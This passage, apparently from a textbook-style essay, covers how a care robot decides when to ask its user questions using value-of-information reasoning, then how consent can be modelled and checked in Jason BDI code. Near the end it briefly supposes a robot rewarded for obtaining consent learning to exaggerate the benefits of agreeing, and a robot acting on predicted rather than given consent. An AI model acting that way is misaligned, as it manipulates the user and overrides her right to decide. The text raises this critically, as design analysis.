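Every question takes some of the user's time and patience. To decide whether it is worth the trouble, the robot can calculate its value of information, which is the expected utility of the best action after the answer minus that of the best action now:

```
VOI = Σ P(answer) × max EU(action | answer)  -  max EU(action)
```

EU is expected utility, and each "max" selects the best available action. To calculate the first part, the robot finds the best dinner for each possible answer and averages the expected utilities of those dinners, weighted by how likely each answer is. The second part is the expected utility of the best dinner it can choose without asking.

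Suppose the robot considers the pleasure-loving and the thrifty user from the earlier calculation equally likely, and that a truthful answer would reveal which one she is. With the same weights as before, the utilities are:

| Dinner | Pleasure-loving user | Thrifty user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | 48 | 14 | 31 |
| Toast | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| "Evil" pizza | 40 | -20 | 10 |
| Local pizza | 45.5 | -34.5 | 5.5 |

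The frozen meal is best for both users, so the robot would serve it whatever the user answered. Asking the question therefore has no value, even though the robot doesn't know which user it is serving.

If the frozen meals run out, the robot's best choice without asking is toast, with an expected utility of 18. If it asks, it would serve the local pizza to a pleasure-loving user (45.5) and toast to a thrifty one (12), for an average of 28.75. Asking therefore adds up to 10.75 points. If the question bothers the user more than that, the robot should make toast without asking. To compare the two, the robot needs to measure the bother on the same scale as health and money.

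The value of the question also depends on what the robot already believes. If it is 98% sure that she is the pleasure-loving user, the answer is worth only 0.93, because the robot would almost certainly serve the right pizza anyway. The answer is worth most, about 14.3, when the robot gives a two-thirds chance that she is pleasure-loving. The robot is most uncertain when that chance is one half, so a robot that asked questions only to reduce its uncertainty would sometimes ask at the wrong time.

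This calculation covers a single dinner, but an answer about her priorities could also help on every later evening when the freezer is empty. The question may therefore be worth asking even if its benefit tonight wouldn't justify it. The robot could ask at a quiet moment instead of when she is hungry.

Sometimes the robot can learn as much by acting as by asking. Suppose it serves toast, and the pleasure-loving user sends it back and asks for the local pizza. If nothing else is lost, the expected result is 28.75 minus half the penalty for a correction, because only one of the two users would correct the robot. Acting first is then better than asking if a correction bothers the user less than twice as much as a question. If the robot started with the pizza, more could be lost, because the shop may not take it back.

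### An assistant that weighs its questions

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this kind of calculation with language models. The method, called REVOIR, was published in September 2026. It works as follows when a user asks an ambiguous question:

1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
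2. It proposes five questions that could clear this up.
3. For each question, it simulates the answer that a user with each meaning would give, and estimates how good its response would then be.
4. The assistant subtracts the costs of asking and answering. It asks the best question only if the result is higher than the value of responding now.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define "value of information" as the expected result after the user answers, and don't subtract the value of acting until they compare the two. This leads to the same decision as the definition above.

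They tested the method on 200 ambiguous questions, held back from a larger set of 2,000, with a language model playing the user. These are some of the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when the conversation ended with the assistant's response:

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, short messages | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, long messages allowed | 5.57 | 0.553 |
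| Reducing uncertainty, long messages allowed | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| Asking until fairly certain | 3.86 | 0.522 |
| Best of 20 attempts | 5.63 | 0.564 |

The differences in correctness are small. REVOIR's main advantage is that it reached similar or better results with fewer questions than the uncertainty-based methods. Generating 20 attempts and picking the best gave better answers but took much more computation. When the simulated user could correct a wrong response, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total, because it relied on the corrections.

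In another test, closer to the care robot's job, an assistant in a simulated kitchen prepares food for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before the meal. After seeing examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for types of user it had seen and 56% for new types. A model trained to ask questions in this task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without examples, REVOIR did about as well as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

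A score of 56%, though, means the assistant still failed to meet more than four in ten preferences. The score also counts every preference equally. An assistant that served the drinks first but used cow's milk would score 50%, even if the user was a vegan who cared far more about the milk. The users were also all simulated. Human judges agreed with the simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues recognise that they still need to test the method with real people.

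Extra reasoning by an ordinary language model did not replace the calculation. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and seemed to spend the effort on composing its answer.

### Asking as a plan

REVOIR has no plan library, but a BDI agent could make the same decision during plan selection, with asking as one more plan for choosing a meal:

```
+!choose(meal)
   : not asked(tonight) & gain(priority, V)
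     & bother(priority, C) & V > C
   <- +asked(tonight);
      !ask(priority);
      !choose(meal).
```

`V` is the value of information, which other software would have to calculate from the user model and the annotations on the plans. If `V` exceeds `C`, a measure of how much the question would bother the user, the robot asks about her priorities and then again pursues the goal of choosing a meal, using whatever it has learned. The programmer would put this plan first in the file, before the dinner plans. The robot can continue with its other intentions while it waits for her reply, but it needs a time limit so that dinner isn't delayed indefinitely if she never answers.

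The belief `asked(tonight)` prevents the robot from repeating itself. Without it, an answer that the robot couldn't understand would leave the value of information as high as before, and the robot would ask again and again. (A question that seeks her permission would need different conditions, since the robot can't skip it just because it expects a yes.)

Some agents already choose what to say based on what the user believes. Chen describes Abdulrahman's conversational templates, which match users' stated beliefs, such as the benefits they see in a behaviour, with prepared explanations. The templates have helped to structure conversations about reducing academic stress, for example. Such a template resembles a BDI plan whose context condition tests a belief about the user. Chen considers the templates proven for well-defined conversations, and her own graphs more adaptable when the user's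 circumstances keep changing.

### Leading questions, tired users and misread answers

How useful a question is also depends on its wording. In a sample dialogue by Chen and colleagues, John complains about his exercise schedule, and the agent asks whether he is no longer motivated to exercise. He replies that he is still motivated but wants more variety. A more compliant user might have agreed, and the agent would have stored the wrong reason.

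Suppose the freezer is empty and the robot asks, "You'd like a nice pizza tonight, wouldn't you?" The pleasure-loving user always says yes, and the thrifty user says yes half the time to be polite. After a yes, the robot should think there is a two-thirds chance that the user is pleasure-loving, and no other dinner is better than toast. Toast is also best after a no, so the leading question is worth nothing, whereas a neutral one would have been worth 10.75. Lists of answers can lead people in a similar way, since they may pick the nearest option when their real reason is missing.

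In the 2025 experiment, 83% of answers to the first "why" question contained new information, but only 27% of answers to the fourth did. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants were tired or had nothing left to add. REVOIR's cost formula for ambiguous questions doesn't account for this decline. It penalizes only messages that exceed a set number of words, so ten short questions in a row would incur no penalty. A care robot's formula should increase the penalty with each further question, and perhaps also count the questions asked the day before.

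Even a truthful answer can mislead the robot if either side misunderstands the other. According to Chen, some participants who were supposed to explain why they might fail to meet a goal instead explained why they had set it. If a user did this with the robot, it might record "I want to live longer" as her reason for not walking.

In the example with the empty freezer, a robot that misreads 10% of answers, and allows for that, can expect to gain 7.35 points from asking, compared with 10.75 if it read every answer correctly. If it misreads a third of them, it gains nothing by asking, and if it also trusts every reading, its expected result falls to 17.4, below the 18 it would get by making toast without asking. The robot could catch some of these errors by repeating its interpretation to the user before it acts, though this would take another exchange.

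Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, if asking carries no penalty, an answer can't lower the expected reward of an assistant that chooses the best of a fixed set of actions. The proof assumes that the assistant updates its beliefs correctly, which a robot doesn't do if it trusts answers it has misread. It also assumes that the question changes only what the assistant knows. The "why" questions in the 2025 experiment may violate this second assumption, because the people who answered them felt less proud than those who answered questions on set topics. Such pride is associated with motivation to pursue a goal, so a robot that keeps asking its user why she didn't walk to the shop could make her less willing to walk there tomorrow.

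## Representing and obtaining consent

Suppose a meal provider offers to plan the user's menus if the robot sends it a record of what she eats. The robot has learned that she puts her health first, and better menus would probably improve it. But the record would reveal her high blood pressure to the provider, so the robot needs her permission to send it. Her permission changes what the robot may do, whereas her answer to a question about her priorities gives it information.

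### Why consent is not another value

Two users could rank health and privacy the same way and expect the same benefit from the menus, yet one might let the robot send the record and the other might refuse, without owing the robot a reason. Sending the record gets the same score in both homes, but the robot is permitted to send it only for the user who agreed.

Consent doesn't make an action good, either. If the robot discovers that the provider's food is high in salt, the first user's agreement still permits it to send the record, but her health is a reason not to.

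Philosophers most often explain the power of consent by the value of autonomy, as Healey (2022) observes in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*. The closest value in the meal tree is following the user's decision, and a designer might try to represent consent as points on that value. This would fail as the user's request for pizza did in Cranefield and colleagues' main test, because once the value was above its target, the robot could send her record without asking and incur no penalty. A higher target or salience would only increase the penalty for ignoring her. Consent should therefore be one of the conditions a plan must meet before the robot compares it with other plans.

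### Singh's argument

In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Munindar Singh (2022) argues that AI ethics has focused on checklists for developers and on dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which one person makes a single decision whose results are known in advance. A working agent makes many decisions under uncertainty, and they affect people other than its user. In Singh's example, an agent posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. This affects the friends' privacy too, so the agent needs their consent as well as hers. Singh writes that, ideally, everyone an action might harm would consent to it.

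That ideal is too demanding if taken literally. The local pizzeria loses a sale whenever the robot orders from the multinational, but it has no right to forbid the order, so a usable account has to specify whose consent counts.

Consent matters so much because it is a normative power, meaning an ability to change what other people may do. Taking someone's car is borrowing if the owner consents and stealing if he doesn't. Scholars disagree about what consent consists of. If it is a state of mind, it is unclear how a private thought could give somebody else permission. If it is a communication, it is unclear what to make of a "yes" said by mistake. Singh's answer is to use both, with nine criteria that he groups according to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's standards for judging communication:

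- **Objective:** the consent is observable, and nobody coerces the person who gives it.
- **Subjective:** she is mentally fit, pays attention, intends to consent, and has true and complete beliefs about the matter.
- **Practical:** she meets legal requirements such as a minimum age, and the party asking neither dominates nor misleads her.

Singh cites Cranefield and colleagues for bringing values into system requirements, and he wants consent to have equal standing. He says that AI researchers had until then used consent without a way to represent or reason about it. His paper sets out a research programme but contains no working model.

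### The conditions in law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence doesn't meet that definition. Ethics and law overlap on the usual conditions:

| Condition | What the GDPR requires | For the dietary record |
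|---|---|---|
| Informed | A written request in clear and plain language, kept distinct from other matters | She knows who will see the record and what it reveals |
| Voluntary | Attention to whether a service depends on consent it doesn't need | She gets dinner even if she refuses |
| Specific | Consent for one or more stated purposes | The provider may plan menus but not sell her vitamins |
| Revocable | Withdrawal at any time, as easy as giving consent | She can stop it by telling the robot |

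Singh's nine criteria cover the first two conditions but not the last two, because the criteria concern whether consent is valid when someone gives it. The robot also needs to know how far that consent extends and when it ends.

Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. The provider can use her address to deliver a meal she has ordered, for example, because the contract requires it. A stricter rule forbids using health data unless the person gives explicit consent or another listed exception applies. A record full of low-salt meals may well count as health data. The GDPR exempts a private person's household activities, but a company that receives the record can't use that exemption.

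The second condition is probably the hardest to meet in a care setting. A user who depends on the robot for her meals may agree to anything it asks, even if nobody threatens her. Singh raises a similar doubt about consent from a desperate person.

### Models that a program can use

Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, took up Singh's proposal. They settle whose consent counts by assigning each resource, such as a photo or a car, to one owner. An agent needs the owner's consent to use or affect it. Each instance of consent has five parts:

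```
(giver, receiver, norms, stated goal, action)
```

When the receiver asks for consent, the norms include at least an authorisation, which permits the action under certain conditions, and a commitment by the receiver to achieve the stated goal. If any part changes, the agents need new consent.

Apeiron and colleagues apply this to Facebook's Tag Suggestions, a feature that allegedly stored users' biometric data without their consent. In the model, a user authorises Facebook to scan an uploaded photo for as long as the account exists, and Facebook commits to suggesting a tag. No authorisation covers storing biometric data, so the ordinary prohibition still applies. The model can therefore identify storage as the violation.

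The model also tracks what happens to each consent. It starts in negotiation and becomes active if the parties agree. It then ends when the parties honour it, one of them violates it or withdraws, or it expires unused.

The rule for violations, as printed, needs a deadline, because it counts a commitment as violated if the action has happened and the goal has not yet come about. If the robot ran this check an hour after sending the record, while the provider was still writing the menu, it would mark the consent as violated, and the model has no way to leave that state.

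The model has not yet run in a real multi-agent system, and Apeiron and colleagues leave user studies to future work. A Utrecht master's thesis, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, tested the model in simulations with three types of agent.

Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, considers robots that pass tasks to other robots. His record of consent lists the person, the permitted actions, the places, the time window, any exclusions, and whether the robot may delegate, which is "no" unless the person has said otherwise. He also proposes a score for deciding when a robot should ask again. With his example weights for a hospital, it is:

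```
0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × age of consent
  + 0.2 × length of chain + 0.2 × ambiguity
```

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. When a patient has agreed to "daily care" and a third robot in the chain is about to give her medicine, the values are 0.6, 0.375, 0.6 and 0.3. The score is 0.495, which is above the example threshold of 0.45, so the robot asks. As in other weighted sums, low values can offset a high one. A completely irreversible action would score only 0.4, below the threshold, if the consent were recent, clear and direct. Haklidir therefore adds a rule that irreversible actions need fresh consent whatever the score. The weights and threshold are illustrative, and he leaves calibrating them to later research.

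Haklidir holds that consent weakens as it ages, whereas Apeiron and colleagues hold that it lasts until someone changes it or a stated condition ends it. On their view, a parent who lends a child the car still consents after falling asleep. This view is easier for a user to follow, since she can find out exactly what she has permitted. An expiry date removes much of the risk that she has forgotten what she permitted.

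### Consent in the BDI cycle

None of these models is written for a BDI language. The Jason code below is an invented illustration for the care robot. Its purpose and expiry date follow the published models, while the plans and the clean-up are new. It begins with a belief that records the user's agreement, and a rule for using it:

```
agreed(send(diet, provider), menu, 20261231)[source(user)].

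permitted(Action, Purpose) :-
   agreed(Action, Purpose, Until)[source(user)]
   & today(Date) & Date <= Until.
```

The belief contains the action, the purpose and the last day the consent holds. The annotation in square brackets records the belief's source, here the user. The GDPR requires whoever relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it, so the robot should also keep the wording of its question and her reply.

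Three plans can then supply a menu:

```
+!get(menu) : permitted(send(diet, provider), menu)
   <- !collect(diet);
      ?permitted(send(diet, provider), menu);
      +sent(diet, provider);
      send(diet, provider);
      !receive(menu).

+!get(menu) : not asked(send(diet, provider), menu)
   <- +asked(send(diet, provider), menu);
      !ask(send(diet, provider), menu);
      !get(menu).

+!get(menu) : true <- !write(menu).
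```

If the robot has consent, it can use the first plan. If it doesn't, and hasn't asked yet, it asks and tries again. If she refuses, only the third plan applies, and the robot writes a menu itself. She still gets dinner, though without the provider's advice, which helps to keep her choice voluntary.

The first plan checks for consent twice because Jason tests a context condition only when it selects the plan. Collecting the record may take an hour, and she could change her mind in the meantime. The line that begins with a question mark tests the belief again, and the plan fails if she has withdrawn her consent.

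The condition applies only to the plan that contains it. Programmers have to remember to add it to any other plan in the library that sends the record, such as one that orders groceries. Apeiron and colleagues' procedure avoids this by checking the action and the resource instead. In Jason, a programmer could route all data sharing through a single sub-goal that makes the check.

The belief `asked` stops the robot from pestering her, but it would also prevent the robot from ever asking again, even after her consent had expired, so the designer has to choose a waiting period. European legislators face the same choice for websites. According to Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit*, the EU's member states agreed in October 2026 to seek a rule that would bar a site from repeating a refused request for the same purpose for at least four months, where the European Commission had proposed six. The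 rule is not yet law and wouldn't cover a robot's questions about dinner, but a pause of several months is a sensible starting point.

How the robot asks also determines whether the user's answer is informed. In *Consent Understanding and Verification for Personalized Assistive Systems*, Jaggi, Carli and colleagues designed a health assistant that presents consent in short sections with summaries and examples. It then asks questions to check the user's understanding, and has her review the section if she answers incorrectly. They cite research in which nearly 45% of participants in clinical studies couldn't name a single risk of the study they had joined. The care robot could similarly check that the user knows who will see her record before it accepts her "yes".

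### Withdrawal during a plan

When the user changes her mind, other software turns her words into a goal, and the robot responds with these plans:

```
+!withdraw(send(diet, Who), menu)
   <- -agreed(send(diet, Who), menu, _)[source(user)];
      .drop_intention(get(menu));
      !clean_up(diet, Who);
      !write(menu).

+!clean_up(diet, Who) : sent(diet, Who)
   <- ask_to_delete(diet, Who).
+!clean_up(diet, Who) : not sent(diet, Who)
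   <- delete_copy(diet).
```

When she withdraws consent, the robot first deletes its record of that consent, then uses a command built into Jason to drop the intention of getting a menu from the provider. If it hasn't yet sent her data to the provider, it deletes the copy it had prepared. Otherwise, it can only ask the provider to delete the data. Under the GDPR, her withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use of her data unlawful.

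In the first plan, the robot notes that it has sent the record just before sending it. If it made the note afterwards, her withdrawal could arrive between the two steps, and the clean-up would treat a record that had left the house as if it were still there. Making the note first leads, at worst, to an unnecessary request to the provider.

Jason handles events and intentions in turn, so the robot could still send the record after she has said "stop" but before it handles that event. The second check doesn't help if the belief is still there. A programmer can shorten the delay by replacing Jason's event selection function with one that puts withdrawals first.

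The last line of the withdrawal plan starts a new menu, because the user still has to eat. By contrast, Jaggi and colleagues' assistant stops operating when its user withdraws consent or rejects any section. It runs on finite-state machines (fixed steps with rules for moving between them). Stopping is a safe default for a chatbot, but a care robot that stopped would punish the user for withdrawing consent.

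Other people may also have received permission through the robot. In *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, Apeiron (2025) describes a man who lets an agent send meeting invitations and lets other agents forward them. One of the agents then invites someone he doesn't want there, and Apeiron asks where one consent ends and another begins. If the provider has passed the dietary record to a kitchen, the robot's clean-up plan may never reach the kitchen's copy.

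### A prediction is not an agreement

No published BDI system appears to learn what its user consents to. In the nearest proposal, *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest that a conversational agent learn how its user weighs privacy against better service.

Their agent describes each situation by whose data is involved, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms of the transfer. It assumes the user has a hidden reward for every action in every situation, which is positive if the benefit to her outweighs the risk. It starts with a range of guesses about this reward and revises their probabilities after each response. Once it is fairly sure, it acts without asking. It asks again only if the situation is new, or if the stakes are high and it is still uncertain.

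In the paper's example, a user wants a restaurant for an anniversary. The agent asks whether it may search past conversations for places the user has mentioned, and the user says no. When the same user later wants a quick lunch, the agent doesn't search those conversations or ask again. This position paper reports no test of the method.

The example works because the agent extends a refusal. If the agent wrongly assumes that the refusal also covers lunch, the user gets a slightly worse recommendation. If the user had said yes and the agent had extended that permission to lunch, it would have read private conversations for a purpose nobody had mentioned. An agent can therefore generalise much more freely from refusals than from permissions.

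A positive reward also isn't permission. If someone takes a man's car without asking, he hasn't given permission, even if he would gladly have lent it. Asking him gives him the chance to set a condition, learn something he didn't know, or refuse without a reason. Acting on a prediction of his answer, even a perfect one, would deprive him of that chance. It would also fail the GDPR's test for consent, since he has made no statement and taken no action.

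Predictions of consent will be imperfect too, and people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they would agree to. Zhang and colleagues mention the "privacy paradox", in which people express concern about their data but share it anyway. A robot that learned from what its user had inadvertently revealed would overestimate what she was willing to share. If its designers rewarded it for obtaining consent, it might also learn to exaggerate the benefits of agreeing.

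### When always asking defeats itself

A robot that asked before opening each cupboard would be annoying. Apeiron and colleagues accept that many actions need no consent, and for others a wrong guess does little harm. If the robot is 95% sure that the user would agree to an action, acting without asking will bother her less on average than asking, as long as an unwanted action would bother her less than 20 times as much as a question. This is surely true of warming her plate.

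The same calculation shows why the argument must be limited to small matters. At 99% confidence the limit rises to 100 times, and with enough confidence the robot could justify any finite harm. The calculation also treats acting without consent only as a risk of displeasing her, so it leaves out the wrong done to someone who would have agreed but was never asked.

The strongest argument against constant asking is that it makes consent worse. Websites have long followed a doctrine called notice and choice, under which a company discloses how it will use people's data and asks them to agree. Singh objects that people accept whatever terms they get, because the terms are complex and non-negotiable. Seymour, Alt and colleagues (2026) judge in *Moving Beyond Clicks* that cookie banners violate the requirements of informed consent. Similarly, a user who says "yes" to her robot for the thirtieth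 time that day has probably stopped paying attention. Singh's criteria require attention as well as a visible answer, so a complete record of her answers would contain very little consent.

Asking once about a whole class of actions is better than guessing. The user might say, "Buy anything I've bought before, up to 20 euros, until I tell you to stop." She has then actually agreed, and the robot only has to work out whether a purchase fits what she said. The European Commission wanted something similar for cookies, with one central setting instead of repeated pop-ups, but the member states removed it from their position, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026).

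A robot may read too much into a broad permission. In one of Haklidir's scenarios, a resident tells a robot to "keep the house tidy", and the robots arrange to throw away expired food. The system classes disposal as irreversible, so it stops and lists the items for the resident to approve. A standing permission should therefore list what it excludes.

For the care robot, a reasonable division might look like this:

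| Action | If the robot is wrong | What it could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Warming her plate | She lets it cool | A prediction |
| Buying the usual bread | She loses a little money | A standing permission |
| Throwing away old food | She can't get it back | A question each time |
| Sending her dietary record | The provider has seen it | Explicit consent for that purpose |

One objection to the first row is that small intrusions add up. A robot that always guesses correctly about plates, curtains and music may leave its user with few decisions of her own, even if no single guess was important enough to ask her about. It could at least tell her what it has assumed, so that she can object.

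For the last row, the robot can still use predictions to drop requests that she would almost certainly refuse, or to choose a moment when she has time to think. But the learning program must not be able to create the belief that she has agreed. The annotation in the Jason example provides some protection, because Jason marks the agent's own conclusions with `source(self)` and the rule for `permitted` accepts only `source(user)`. The plan for sending her record therefore remains unavailable until she says yes, however confident the robot is that she would.
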